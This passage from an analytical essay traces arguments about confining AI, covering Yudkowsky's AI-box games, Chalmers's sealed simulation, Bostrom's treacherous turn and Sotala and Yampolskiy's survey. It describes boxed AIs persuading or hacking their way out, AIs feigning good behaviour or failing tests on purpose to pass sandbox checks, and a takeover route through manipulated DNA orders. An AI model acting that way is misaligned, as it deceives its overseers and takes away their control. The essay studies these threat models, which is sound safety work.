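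For these reasons, "intrinsically impractical" is too strong. Vinge gave a good reason to distrust a box when its occupant wants to get out and people outside act on the occupant's advice. He didn't show that every form of confinement must fail. His "little doubt" about the escape is an intuition, although the arithmetic makes it reasonable.

### Built-in rules and the pressure of competition

The proposal also offered an alternative to locking the machine up. Its makers could build rules into its mind, as in Isaac Asimov's stories, where laws forbid robots to harm people. Vinge thought that rules strict enough to be safe would leave a device clearly less able than one without them, and that human competition would therefore favour the more dangerous models.

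This forecast is about whether developers will build rules into the machine's mind, not whether they will confine it. A company that built a machine without rules and kept it in a vault would fit the forecast, while one that put a strictly rule-bound machine on the internet would not. The public release of ChatGPT therefore does not settle whether Vinge was right about this.

Earlier in the same section, Vinge made a broader claim about competition. He argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage so compelling that laws or customs against it merely ensure that someone else gets it first. He was writing about bans on building the technology, but the same reasoning extends easily to isolation, because a box also limits what its owner can get from the machine. A mind that thinks a million times faster than its guards will spend nearly all its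 time waiting for them to read its output, and a rival who removes the guards will get far more out of it. Vinge did not draw that conclusion in the essay, however, so he should not be credited with the explicit forecast of release that Sotala and Yampolskiy made in 2015.

Vinge's forecast about rules is open to doubt because it assumes that whoever builds or buys these machines will choose ability over safety, and people often don't. A bank, for example, will turn down a brilliant clerk who might rob it. Competition can reward restraint when the machine's owner would soon suffer the harm. The forecast is more convincing where the harm would fall on other people or come much later.

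Drexler also took competition seriously, writing that its pressure made stopping virtually impossible. He wanted a comfortable lead because people who felt they might lose the race might well panic. He and Vinge disagreed about whether the leader would have time to be careful. Being careful looks difficult on Drexler's own account, since he thought that with advanced AI a lag of a single day could be fatal.

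### Granted assumption, with a forecast about something else

In his essay, Vinge took the idea of isolation from Drexler, assumed it was in place and argued that it would fail. His example is about a box that developers have built and are using, though his word "impractical" could suggest that they would not bother with one.

Vinge's argument differs slightly from the six steps in the previous section. He considered ways to avoid the danger and rejected each in turn. Governments could not prevent the Singularity, confinement would not hold a superintelligence, and rules would lose out to competition. He then asked how bad the result could be and answered "pretty bad", with human extinction as one possibility. He did not treat an escape as a catastrophe in itself, and he also described a future in which humans became their own successors and lived in a golden age. His example of the prisoner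 in the house therefore supports the claim that a box would leak, but the claim that a leak would be disastrous depends on the rest of the essay.

Vinge made a checkable forecast about when greater-than-human intelligence would arrive. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and said he gave dates so that nobody could accuse him of vagueness. In December 2026 that window still had four years left. He attached no date or probability to his argument about isolation.

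Vinge probably did not expect a superintelligence to be isolated, given what he wrote about computers elsewhere in the essay. He listed four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that wake up, large networks that wake up together with their users, close links between people and machines, and improvements to human biology. Developers could box only the first. He thought the decisive event would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved. He imagined them protesting that they had just been "tweaking some parameters", and such researchers are unlikely to have confined the system beforehand. He added that if networking were widespread enough by then, it might seem as if all our artefacts had woken at once.

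## The AI-box experiment of 2002

Vinge had "little doubt" that a fast mind could free itself by giving its masters advice, but he offered only an intuition. Nine years later Eliezer Yudkowsky, then a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, tested a small part of the idea on people. In an online chat, he played a boxed AI and tried to persuade a volunteer, who played the gatekeeper, to let him out.

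### Who brought up the box

Yudkowsky announced the first two games in July 2002, in a message to the Extropians mailing list, a forum for enthusiasts of future technology. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002) begins with a dialogue meant to sound familiar. Person1 asks why the builders of an AI shouldn't keep it in sealed hardware, with one channel to its original programmers, until they are convinced it is safe. Person2 replies that this might work for an AI less intelligent than people, but that a "transhuman" AI, one more intelligent than people, would convince them to let it out however good the security was. Person2's reason is that "Humans are not secure." When Person1 can't imagine how words alone could do that, and points out that a gatekeeper can always say no, Person2 proposes a bet.

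In this dialogue, Person1 recommends isolation. Person2 accepts the sealed hardware and disputes only whether it would be enough. Neither predicts what developers will do.

Yudkowsky wrote both parts, but real people had made Person1's case to him. In December 1998 Brian Atkins told the same mailing list that it seemed "a little far-fetched" to think an AI would break out of any containment. After several subscribers disagreed, Atkins (1998) described a corporation that builds a superintelligent AI to crush its rivals and keeps it in a locked facility, cut off from the internet, with very strict procedures for the staff who deal with it. He suggested that these measures would surely contain the AI.

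On the same day, Robin Hanson suggested creating many AIs in contained environments, watching how they treated each other, and releasing those whose behaviour seemed reliably moral. Yudkowsky (1998) answered that an AI people could safely contain was not the sort they needed to worry about.

These exchanges partly support Yudkowsky and Soares's recollection that sceptics used to bring up the box. But Atkins and Hanson described only what a careful builder could do, and didn't claim that builders would surely do it.

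In a 1998 reply to Atkins, Yudkowsky listed software bugs, manipulation of the staff and hardware tricks as ways a boxed AI could escape. He already thought that developers who isolated their AI would be at a severe disadvantage. He estimated that running an AI inside layers of protective software might slow it down a thousandfold, and that less scrupulous groups would then have an AI ten years earlier. He allowed that there might be a 5% chance of everything going right, but he didn't want to bet the planet on it.

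A year later, in a message about whether anyone could restrain a runaway AI, Yudkowsky (1999) supposed for the sake of argument that he had one locked on an isolated computer that could only print to a text terminal. In the same sentence he called this "fairly unrealistic" for the first transhuman AI, which he thought would more likely run on a supercomputer or on many machines across the internet.

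Yudkowsky's choice of opponents is further evidence. He wrote on his web page about the experiment that his policy was to play only against people who advocated a box. When a subscriber called the experiment ridiculous and asked what it could prove, Yudkowsky replied that people had been saying they would build an AI and keep it boxed until it convinced them it was friendly. He said they couldn't imagine anything it might say that would change their minds against their will, and that the experiment was meant to show they were wrong.

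### The games

The two players met in a private text chat. The gatekeeper had to keep talking for at least two hours, but could decide beforehand to believe anything, as firmly as he liked. If he had not released the AI by the end, Yudkowsky paid him. Both players promised to reveal only the result.

| Game | Money at stake | Result |
|---|---|---|
| March 2002, Nathan Russell as gatekeeper | Yudkowsky pays $10 if he stays in the box | Russell released him |
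| July 2002, David McFadzean as gatekeeper | Yudkowsky pays $20 if he stays in the box | McFadzean released him |
| Three later games | Gatekeepers stake thousands of dollars on keeping him in | One release, two refusals |

McFadzean had watched Russell lose and was still sure that nothing could persuade him. Yudkowsky recalled that his game with McFadzean took about four hours, so McFadzean listened for roughly two hours longer than he had to.

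Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that people then began to offer him large sums, such as $5,000, if he could talk them into releasing him. They seemed to him curious rather than sincerely convinced that a transhuman AI would fail, so they didn't really meet his condition for opponents. But the money tempted him, so he checked that they could afford to lose it and played three of them. He won the first game and lost the other two, then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

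### Rules for a hard case

Yudkowsky wrote out the full rules only after the second game, as a suggestion for anyone who wanted to repeat the experiment. Nearly all the rules favour the gatekeeper, who can win by typing "no" for two hours. He doesn't need a reason, and he can step out of character whenever he likes. The AI player can't offer him real money or make real threats, and wins only if the gatekeeper reports that he let the AI out.

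A partial escape doesn't count as a win for the AI, whether it talks the gatekeeper into a limited internet connection or persuades a night janitor. With a real superintelligence, either would probably end the containment. In October 2000, Dan Fabulich had already imagined such an AI constantly begging its captors for a little monitored access ("Just a web browser!") and doubted that a liberal democracy could refuse forever.

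The experiment is a poor simulation of how a laboratory would guard a dangerous machine. It leaves out the most likely escape routes, as well as some things that would help the guards, such as colleagues, a supervisor and the right to end the conversation. But the rules suit the claim that Yudkowsky was defending. *AI-box experiment*, an article from the sceptical website RationalWiki, quotes that claim from his protocol: "a transhuman can take over a human mind through a text-only terminal". If the AI player could win by reaching the janitor, a box advocate would propose a better-trained janitor. Under Yudkowsky's rules, the advocate has to explain why a determined person who knew what was coming let the AI out.

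Anders Sandberg, who ten years later co-wrote *Thinking inside the box*, thought the experiment would make a good role-playing game. He suggested adding a committee of gatekeepers and a background story to give the players a motive. Yudkowsky said he would be interested in the results but asked Sandberg to report them as role-playing. He thought a game should give both sides a fair chance, whereas finding that the AI player had no chance would have been a perfectly good result for the experiment. He also thought a game should let the AI escape by hiding something harmful in a design that people accept from it, which his own rules don't allow. By his own account, Yudkowsky was not trying to reproduce what would happen in practice.

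### What five games can support

On his website, Yudkowsky calls the results anecdotal evidence, which is about right. They are still good evidence against a person's claim that no sequence of words could make him open the box. If a man says this and opens it the same evening, he was wrong about himself, and other people who feel equally sure should be less confident.

The games are much weaker evidence of how often gatekeepers give in. If each of the five had only a 1% chance of doing so, three or more releases would happen about once in 100,000 such series, so the chance for these players was almost certainly higher. But they were not a random sample, and a laboratory would choose its guards more carefully than Yudkowsky chose his opponents.

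Five games are too few to show whether people are more likely to hold out when they have thousands of dollars to lose. Both refusals came in the last three games, when the gatekeepers had that much at stake. But if the money made no difference, two refusals falling at random among the five games would both land in the last three 30% of the time.

A box advocate might also complain that the test was one-sided, because if Yudkowsky had lost every game, he could have said that a superintelligence would do better. This is true, but it isn't a trick. Almost everyone expected him to lose, so a win was much more surprising than a loss would have been.

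### The gatekeepers and the secret

Hal Finney, another subscriber, was impressed by the results but wondered how committed the gatekeepers had been. They said they were firm, but Finney (2002) asked what they thought would happen if they changed their minds, and why they wanted to keep the AI in at all. He suggested that others question the gatekeeper in public before the game and give him reasons to refuse. Yudkowsky called this a very interesting point and promised to suggest it next time.

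Finney's doubt is serious. In the first two games, releasing the AI cost the gatekeeper $10 or $20 and harmed nobody, whereas a real gatekeeper might believe that everyone's life depended on refusing. The usual reply is that a real gatekeeper would also have much more to gain. A player knows that the other player can't cure his mother's cancer, while someone guarding a real superintelligence might believe that it could. It is hard to say which difference matters more, and the games don't help, because neither the danger nor the benefit was real in them.

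The secrecy is harder to defend. RationalWiki's article objects that it is contrary to scientific method, and outsiders certainly can't check what happened. Yudkowsky explained that he didn't want people to read the transcript and say it wouldn't have convinced them. If box advocates didn't know what had moved the gatekeeper, they would find it harder to persuade themselves that it couldn't happen to them. This is shrewd psychology, but the secrecy also keeps readers from finding out whether what worked on Russell and McFadzean would work on someone whose job was to guard a real machine. It is not much reason to think that anyone cheated, since the gatekeepers confirmed the results themselves.

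Other people have played since. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, a gatekeeper reports trying to win but releasing the AI anyway. The two players lived together and didn't register the game in advance, so their result adds little beyond showing that someone other than Yudkowsky can win as the AI.

*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* raises a different doubt. Its author estimates that the AI player wins about half of these games, but very much doubts that Yudkowsky, if he were in prison, could talk a guard into releasing him within a few hours. Most people would share that doubt. One reasonable reply is that a prison guard doesn't have to listen for two hours and usually can't open every gate alone, whereas the experiment tested one person who had agreed to stay. But this reply also suggests that a box might be a good deal stronger with several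 guards who are free to walk away.

### A human in place of the machine

The games matter because Yudkowsky is not a superintelligence. The experiment contains a second a fortiori argument: if a human can talk his way out, something far more persuasive should manage it more easily. Finney made this point even while raising his doubt about the gatekeepers.

The inference depends on it being possible to be clearly more persuasive than the best human talkers, and research on language models now suggests that it is. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that AI models were more persuasive in conversation than people who had a financial incentive to succeed. It also found that people went along with a model less often over repeated interactions, once they had seen that it was unreliable. That would reassure a gatekeeper, but a boxed AI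 could get round it by being reliable until the one occasion that mattered.

Models can also persuade people of false claims. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026) tested several leading models, with instructions that allowed them to lie, and found that they could raise people's belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. People who had been talked into a theory trusted AI more afterwards than those who had been talked out of one. Telling the model to say only accurate things made it much worse at promoting the theories, and later corrections undid the increase in belief. One model almost always refused to promote the theories.

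None of these safeguards would help a gatekeeper much. The first two work only if the model does what people want, which the gatekeeper of a hostile AI can't assume, and a correction is no use after the AI has been let out. Still, changing someone's opinion about a conspiracy is very different from getting a trained guard to break the one rule of the job. These experiments show that AI can be more persuasive than people, but not that it can persuade anyone of anything.

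Some later writers have treated the matter as settled. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018), a paper about the dangers of messages from aliens, describes a scenario in which people run an AI from such a message in a box on the Moon, with bombs ready to end the experiment. According to the paper, current research indicates that even well-designed boxes are useless against a sufficiently intelligent AI. It cites Armstrong and colleagues, but they recommended always using physical controls. A box can be worth having even if it isn't enough on its own, and five secret games don't show that boxes are useless.

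### The complaint that nobody would be in the box

The day after the announcement, Colin Hales (2002) told the list that he had trouble imagining how the AI had ended up in a box. He argued that a mind can't learn to understand people in isolation, any more than someone could learn the piano by correspondence without fingers, ears or a keyboard. An AI that understood its jailer well enough to talk its way out would have had to gain that understanding in the world, and so "would never be in the bottle in the first place".

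Hales assumed the box was meant as a realistic scenario and found it unrealistic, which is close to the forecast reading. Yudkowsky replied within half an hour that he mostly agreed, but that some people would still argue for a larger box, such as a sealed laboratory, or would want to train the AI with exposure to the outside before boxing it. He wrote that all of this was moot if one could clearly show that humans couldn't keep the AI in the box.

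This short reply is the best evidence of how Yudkowsky used the box. Someone had told him that the AI would never be in a box. If he had been forecasting that it would be, he would have had to defend the forecast. Instead, he more or less conceded the point and explained why his argument didn't depend on the AI being boxed.

Hales was right that the first AIs able to hold a persuasive conversation would not be boxed, though not for the reason he gave. Developers train language models on enormous amounts of human writing, and anyone can then run a downloaded model on a computer with no network connection. This is the second possibility Yudkowsky mentioned. Developers could have isolated their systems after training but chose to sell them.

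In a second message, Hales went further, arguing that isolation would make an AI worse. He compared it to prison, where offenders see more examples of bad behaviour. He said an AI that started in a box would learn from isolation and deprivation, which he called a recipe for "an AI worth fearing". He wanted the AI out of the box from the first day so that it could learn niceness by experiencing it.

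If Hales is right, the monotonicity premise is doubtful, because an isolated AI would be more dangerous than an open one. But he objected to isolating an AI while it learns, and developers could let it learn among others and isolate it afterwards. Hales didn't claim that openness was safe either. He wrote that either it would work or everyone would die.

### "That Alien Message"

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in May 2008 with a short story, *That Alien Message*, in which humanity is the prisoner. The people in it have an average IQ of 140. One night the stars begin to flicker in a pattern aimed at Earth, one bit per second. After about a month and a half, people have received about four million bits, which form a picture, and the next picture comes ten years later.

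With a decade to study each picture, humanity works out the physics of the senders' universe and realises that its own world is a simulation running on their computers. The senders are slow and not very bright, and a million years pass before they explain how to signal back. Humanity then pretends to be stupid, talks the senders into giving it internet access, breaks into their computers and tricks someone into mixing vials whose contents assemble themselves into tiny machines. From the first conversation, this takes three days for the senders and half a billion years for humanity.

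The captors in the story lose despite their strong advantages. They own the hardware, they let in only a little information, and nothing can get out for a million years.

In other ways, the prisoners in the story have large advantages. Living through half a billion years in three days means they think about 60 billion times faster than their captors, or some 60,000 times faster than Vinge's prisoner did. If the pictures kept coming every ten years, the prisoners received about 100,000 of them before anyone could reply, enough for a silent film of an hour and ten minutes. Their captors also suspect nothing, whereas the guard in the 2002 games was forewarned and determined, and faced a merely human prisoner. The story therefore doesn't show what would happen if an overwhelmingly superior prisoner met careful guards.

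It is also unclear whether the prisoners could learn so much about their captors' minds. They might be able to work out the physics from the pictures, but creatures with very different psychologies could live under the same physics. In the story, the prisoners partly overcome this by watching the senders for ages and then studying them in conversation for thirty of the senders' minutes, which is about three and a half million years for the prisoners. But Yudkowsky chose the ending, so the story can explain the argument but isn't evidence for it.

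He drew a lesson about evidence from the story. People had told him that there is a limit to how much anyone can deduce from a finite amount of data. He agreed, but thought the limit was far beyond anything human scientists have achieved. A summary that LessWrong republished with the story gives only this lesson and leaves out the escape. A description of the 2024 film version, Rational Animations' *That Alien Message*, says instead that it illustrates the advantages a superintelligence could have "even under highly constrained conditions". Both readings are fair. On the second, the story has the same form as the experiment, and the constraints are there to make the escape harder.

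Yudkowsky interrupts the story to mention that whenever its characters try to build a powerful AI, the hardware melts. He says he needs to postulate this so that human beings will still be around decades later. The melting hardware is plainly an assumption rather than a prediction about computers, and so is the one-bit-per-second channel.

### Granted assumption, with no forecast of release

In both the experiment and the story, Yudkowsky assumed for the sake of argument that the AI was isolated. For the experiment, he took the idea from people who recommended isolation, and he had already called one version of it unrealistic in 1999. Someone who read only the rules, which describe a sealed machine and a single gatekeeper, could still conclude that he expected laboratories to look like that.

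In these messages, though, he wrote nothing about companies selling the public access to AI, as they later did. His doubts about the box in these years concerned hardware, training and the speed lost to security, and he worried that unscrupulous groups would build an AI first. His flat statement that developers won't box their AIs dates from 2025.

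## Chalmers in 2010 and Bostrom in 2014: isolation as a plan and as a stage of development

Vinge and Yudkowsky argued against boxes that other people had proposed, but the philosopher David Chalmers proposed one himself. Nick Bostrom wrote a much-quoted story in which researchers test an AI in isolation and then approve the next step. These texts contain some of the best evidence for a critic who wants to show that writers on AI risk expected AI to be isolated.

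### Chalmers's sealed world

In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), Chalmers asked how people could improve their chances if AI systems began to design ever more intelligent successors. One of his answers was to create the first such systems inside a simulated world. An AI could do as it liked there without acting directly on our world, and the designers would choose the laws of the simulation so that nothing the AI did could open a way out. They would watch it in many environments. If it seemed benign, they would allow it limited communication, and later a body and access to its own code; otherwise, they could leave it in the simulation. Chalmers thought switching off conscious systems would be a form of genocide, so he suggested slowing the simulation down instead.

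Chalmers called the ideal version a "leakproof singularity" but argued that it was "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI is no use to people unless it affects them, and even watching it lets information out. Its creators will presumably have some way to give it more access, so it only has to persuade them to use it, perhaps by telling them how many dying people it could save. An AI that couldn't talk to them but had read human texts could work out their psychology and tailor its behavior to whoever was watching.

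The designers would therefore have to stop information about people from getting in as well. Even that might fail, because a superintelligence could study the simulated world's quirks for clues about its designers. Chalmers concluded that a superintelligence that wants to leave a virtual world almost certainly will.

Chalmers still wrote that "we should certainly design AI in virtual worlds". He hoped this would help in the early stages, when systems were at human level or somewhat above it. The host computer would limit how fast they could improve. If designers gave the virtual world a simple physics and ran the AIs' minds separately from it, the AIs would find no brains in their simulated bodies, which would make it harder for them to redesign themselves. Chalmers thought these limits might not be a bad thing, since they would give people time to observe the systems.

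This is a recommendation, and Chalmers was much less sure that developers would follow it. He called it "far from clear" that people could impose such constraints, because financial, intellectual or military competition might lead developers to ignore them. In a footnote he recalled asking cadets and staff at West Point, the US military academy, whether the government might try to prevent advanced AI. They thought not, because a foreign power would then be more likely to develop it first. He did find it "not unreasonable to expect at least an initial period" of safe observation, but only if developers gave the systems no way out and didn't communicate with them.

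A talk Chalmers gave the year before is better evidence for the critics. According to *the leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of the talk, he compared four ways to improve on human-level intelligence. Direct programming was "really hard", brain emulation would not extend far enough, and learning was "still hard". He favored simulated evolution, which needs an environment for the AIs to evolve in. The blogger says he argued that this was both the most plausible route to superintelligence and the safest.

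That is close to a forecast of isolation, and so far it looks wrong. Today's language models came from learning rather than evolution, and developers gave them enormous amounts of human writing from the start, which breaks another of Chalmers's rules, "Minimize input". But the forecast was mainly about method. If the report is accurate, Chalmers expected a simulated world because he expected evolution to produce AI, not because he was relying on companies to be cautious.

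Chalmers's argument about danger doesn't depend on the simulated world. In a separate section on values, he wrote that people could expect disaster if a powerful AI had the wrong values, and that indifference to human survival would be enough to cause it. Developers who skip the sealed stage still have to get the values right, but they lose a relatively safe chance to find out what their system values.

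### The oracle

Two years later, *Thinking inside the box*, by three Oxford researchers, was more skeptical of virtual worlds. It warned against "naively relying" on one to confine a question-answering oracle and recommended physical controls "in all cases". The paper also saw "grounds to direct high-intelligence AI research to explore the oracle AI model", since it considered containing an oracle and keeping its answers accurate strictly easier than making a general AI safe.

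If nobody builds a boxed oracle, much of this advice has no use, but the discouraging findings still matter. In their abstract, the three researchers describe the general problem of making a superintelligence safe as considerably harder than expected, and add that "even this narrow approach" presents considerable challenges. The paper therefore contains its own a fortiori argument about how hard control is. An oracle is supposed to be the easy case, so if its makers can't control a machine that only answers questions, they should expect more trouble with one that also sends emails and runs programs.

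Its conclusion is about a single team with an oracle. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2013), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, also considered other teams. They raised the objection to their own view that we could "just keep potentially dangerous AIs safely confined", for instance without internet access. They replied that this would pit human intelligence against superhuman intelligence and might only delay the danger. If one team built and successfully confined a superintelligence, others would probably be close behind and might be less careful. Governments racing for the same advantage might put speed before safety.

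Muehlhauser and Bostrom nevertheless thought confinement could be useful "as an extra precaution" during the development of a safe AI. Bostrom had thus recommended boxes twice by the end of 2013. The second time, he also warned that other developers might not bother with them, which he would have had no reason to do if he had expected every laboratory to seal its AI.

### One precaution among several

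Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) treats boxing as one of several ways to limit what an AI can do. The AI's makers could also reward it for cooperating, deliberately weaken it, or install tripwires that shut it down if it does something suspicious. Bostrom puts methods for shaping the AI's goals in a separate group.

Bostrom distinguished physical boxes from limits on information. A locked door would not be enough for a physical box, because an AI with no other equipment might turn its own circuits into a radio transmitter by computing in certain patterns. Metal mesh around the machine would block the signal, but he wondered how many equally subtle weaknesses nobody had thought of. To limit information, the makers could cut the AI off from networks, let it communicate only in text, or restrict it to yes-or-no answers. Complete isolation would be hard to achieve, since even someone who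 only measured the AI's power consumption would receive information that the AI could manipulate.

Bostrom thought developers should treat physical confinement as "icing on the cake" and rely mainly on other precautions. In remarks published in Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* (2015), he granted that limiting an AI's abilities could help in the early stages, but said nobody could expect to keep a superintelligence confined "forever, or even for a short time".

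Bostrom's book comes close to stating the monotonicity premise. He wrote that physical confinement might fail to make an AI safe, but was unlikely to cause a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened. He thought its main disadvantage was that it makes the AI less useful, and he also worried that it might give people a false sense of security. He also used the a fortiori argument when discussing how to control an AI through rewards that people hand out. He warned that even a boxed superintelligence might seize the rewards, and that doing so might be "like taking candy from a baby" for one that started outside the box.

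Bostrom's account of how a superintelligence might take over the world treats confinement as only a possibility. In the general version, the AI improves itself, hides its intentions and prepares in secret. If its makers have confined it to an isolated computer, "perhaps for safety reasons", it persuades its gatekeepers to connect it or hacks its way out. However, the accompanying diagram includes an escape, which a critic could fairly cite as evidence that he assumed confinement.

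In Bostrom's detailed example, which he took from Yudkowsky, the AI has internet access from the beginning, so it doesn't need to escape. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make DNA to order, then gets someone to mix the products by paying, blackmailing or fooling them. Bostrom wrote that an AI without internet access would need additional steps.

He also forecast, fairly accurately, that a superintelligence would "presumably be born into a highly networked world". He doubted that the network connection mattered much, because one pliable human helper would probably be enough. In these pages, confinement is an obstacle that the superintelligence may or may not face, and the scenario has fewer steps without it.

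### The treacherous turn

The passage that best suits the critics comes in a chapter on whether doom is the default outcome. Bostrom considered a plan to test an AI in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that keeps it apart from other systems, and to release it only if it behaved well. He thought the plan was flawed because an unfriendly AI would also behave well, in order to get out. It might even fail some tests deliberately to hide its abilities. Once it is too strong for people to stop, it has no reason to keep pretending. Bostrom called this change in behavior the treacherous turn.

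A made-up example shows how this spoils the test. Suppose an AI is equally likely to be friendly or unfriendly, and a friendly AI passes 99% of the time. If an unfriendly AI is too clumsy to hide its intentions and passes only 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the AI is friendly from 50% to about 83%. If an unfriendly AI is clever enough to know what the examiners want, it also passes 99% of the time, and a pass leaves the probability at 50%.

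Bostrom turned this into a story in which AI systems become more capable over years and decades, and people put them to work driving trains, cars and military vehicles. A driverless truck crashes into oncoming traffic and a drone fires at civilians. Engineers respond by building smarter systems, which have fewer accidents, so people conclude that smarter AI is safer AI. A group of researchers then tests a new kind of AI in a sandbox, and its behavior improves as they make it more intelligent. Anyone who still objects has a record of failed warnings, and large industries have a stake in going ahead. The researchers get approval for "the final step".

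Bostrom introduced this story with "Consider the following scenario", and it includes a sandbox because he was attacking a plan that uses one. But a story can also convey what its author finds plausible, and in this one the most advanced AI spends time in isolation before anybody uses it. AI is also widespread on the roads and used in the armed forces. A reader who takes the story as a forecast should therefore treat the widespread commercial use as part of the forecast, as well as the sandbox.

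*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, an excerpt on a university website, is more definite than the book about the AI's release. It includes the sentence "The researchers let the AI out of its sandbox." The book doesn't have this sentence and goes straight from the green light to "And so we boldly go—into the whirling knives." The extra sentence makes the release from isolation the climax of the story. The excerpt also omits one of Bostrom's reasons why nobody would listen to the objector, the "safety rituals" that make developers look responsible without slowing them down much.

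The treacherous turn can happen without a sandbox, because Bostrom defines it only as an AI cooperating while it is weak and striking when it is strong. In another of his examples, an AI aims to make its sponsor happy. It gives helpful answers, has a delightful personality and earns money, until it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better. That AI could be on sale to the public the whole time. The calculation about the test is also the same if the examiners are a million customers, provided that the AI can tell what they want to see.

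Isolation affects the AI's reasons for behaving well. A boxed AI behaves well partly to get out. An AI that is already out lacks that motive, but still has reason to avoid alarming people who could switch it off. It would also have more opportunities to do harm, and might give itself away by taking one too early. That would be a useful warning if the damage were small.

The treacherous turn also exposes a weakness in Bostrom's claim that boxes rarely backfire. In his story, good results from the sandbox help persuade people to go ahead, and researchers might have been more nervous without the test. A temporary box could therefore be worse than none if people read a pass as proof of safety. This doesn't refute the monotonicity premise, which compares an AI that stays in its box with the same AI outside.

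A reader in 2026 could object that ordinary language models are helpful because developers trained them to be, and that most show no sign of biding their time. This is a reasonable objection to the view that all good behaviour is a pretence. It is weaker against Bostrom, whose argument concerns an AI that has conflicting goals and can plan far ahead. But his argument is hard to test by watching how an AI behaves. If a dangerous AI would behave just like a safe one, years of good behaviour can't count for much against his argument, and researchers have to look for other evidence, such as how the system reasons. Bostrom thought a clever enough AI might learn to disguise its reasoning too.

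Brian Clegg, a reviewer quoted in *Superintelligence 13*, a reading-group post about the book, had a more practical objection. He felt that Bostrom had largely assumed that people couldn't contain such an AI, and had not thought enough about simple ways to turn it off, such as shutting down the power station that supplies it. The treacherous turn is a partial answer, because people would have no reason to cut the power to an AI that seemed to be working well. But if Clegg is right, a boxed superintelligence is less dangerous than Bostrom believed, because it runs in one known place. The objection is much weaker for an AI that customers use through data centres in several countries.

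### "Brain in a box in a basement"

The phrase "brain in a box in a basement" uses the word "box" differently. It is a nickname for the idea that a small project, working out of sight, will suddenly produce an AI far more powerful than anything else in the world. The box here is just a computer, which may well be connected to the internet. The phrase describes who builds the AI and how suddenly it arrives, not whether it is isolated. A government project with thousands of engineers could also keep its AI in a sealed bunker.

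People who held this view meant it as a forecast of how AI would arrive, so events can count against it. Readers can easily confuse it with an argument about isolation because both describe a few people alone with a machine that the public has never seen, deciding what to do with it. The machine is out of reach in the argument about isolation because its makers have disconnected it, and in the forecast because the public doesn't know about it.

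Bostrom accepted part of the basement picture. He thought the step from roughly human ability to superintelligence would more likely be fast (hours, days or weeks) or moderately fast than slow (years or decades). In one illustrative model, people double a system's power every 18 months until it contributes as much to its own improvement as they do. The next doubling takes seven and a half months, and just under 18 months after that point the system is a thousand times more powerful.

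He combined this with the history of technological races. The gap between the first and second superpowers was about 49 months for testing a fission bomb and one month for putting a person in space. If rivals are usually months or years apart and the final step takes weeks, the leader will finish before anyone else begins. A slower step could have the same result. Bostrom imagined two projects six months apart, each needing nine months to reach the point where its AI mainly improves itself and three more to reach superintelligence. The leader reaches superintelligence three months before its rival's AI starts mainly improving itself.

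This explains why his scenarios so often come down to one group and one decision. He thought events were likely to go this way, so the pattern was more than a storytelling convenience. He was much less committed to the idea that the group would work in a basement. He wrote that the successful project might be a very large research programme or a small group, and that he couldn't rule out a lone hacker. He also thought governments would probably try to nationalise any project on their territory that seemed close to success, which would end private development.

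Developments since 2014 fit Bostrom's story badly in some ways. Several large companies have released a series of models, each somewhat better than the last. They still build each model in private and then decide whether to release it, as in his story. A defender can add that his forecast was about the last stretch before superintelligence, which may still be sudden. But a single decision to release now looks less likely than it did in 2014.

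Bostrom considered whether an AI might behave because it had to get along with others of similar power, as a wealthy foundation obeys the law whatever its founder intended. He rejected this as a safeguard if progress was fast or moderately fast, because one AI would then be too far ahead for anybody to punish. That objection is much weaker if progress is slow and many AIs keep pace with one another, though he warned that each AI would still use whatever power it had for its own ends. A critic can therefore make a strong case against his argument based on the speed of progress and the number of competitors, whether or not those competitors isolate their AIs.

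## Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015: a survey that expected AI to be released

Chalmers and Bostrom worried that some developers would not bother to isolate their AI. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (2015), Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy predicted that even owners who isolated their AI at first would probably stop doing so. The paper surveys proposals for dealing with dangerous AI and cites more than 300 works. Sotala was at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the later name of Yudkowsky's institute, and Yampolskiy was at the University of Louisville.

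The survey is about artificial general intelligence, which Sotala and Yampolskiy defined as AI that performs at or above human level in a wide variety of domains, including new ones. A physics journal published it online on 19 December 2014, almost eight years before ChatGPT. They had released an earlier version, *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2013), as a technical report.

### A first line of defence

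Sotala and Yampolskiy reported a consensus that external constraints such as boxes might buy time with less advanced systems but would be useless against a truly superintelligent one. They then described several ways to run a box. Yampolskiy had suggested asking only "safe questions", which people could in principle answer without the AI. For example, a researcher with two possible cancer treatments could ask which to pursue first, since the researcher could find the better one anyway. A hostile AI could still name the worse one, and patients could lose years as a result. The guards could also include questions whose answers they already knew, or leave something tempting where the AI was forbidden to go and see whether the AI took it.

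Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves viewed boxing favourably, with reservations. They called it a first line of defence and thought it might be worth developing cheap software packages for it, so that a team that unexpectedly produced an AGI would have some protection. They worried that such a team might run the package and feel it had done its duty. Still, they listed both confinement and question-answering oracles among the most promising proposals for the medium term.

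Sotala and Yampolskiy also wrote that constraints make an AI less useful to its owner, which makes it less likely that everyone will adopt them. So that list alone doesn't show that they expected AI to be boxed. For boxing to solve the problem, every successful project would have to use it, at least until somebody had built a safe AGI. Suppose that ten projects succeed and each has a 90% chance of keeping its AI boxed. If these chances are independent, the chance that all ten AIs stay boxed is only about 35%.

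### Why owners would let the AI act

The forecast appears under the heading "Oracles are likely to be released". Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the owners of an oracle or a boxed AGI would be tempted to turn it into an agent that acts on its own, because an agent would serve them better. "Release" here means letting the AI act without a person approving each step, not selling it to the public. An investment fund that secretly let an AI trade freely would have released it, but a company that sold a billion people a chatbot that only answers questions would not.

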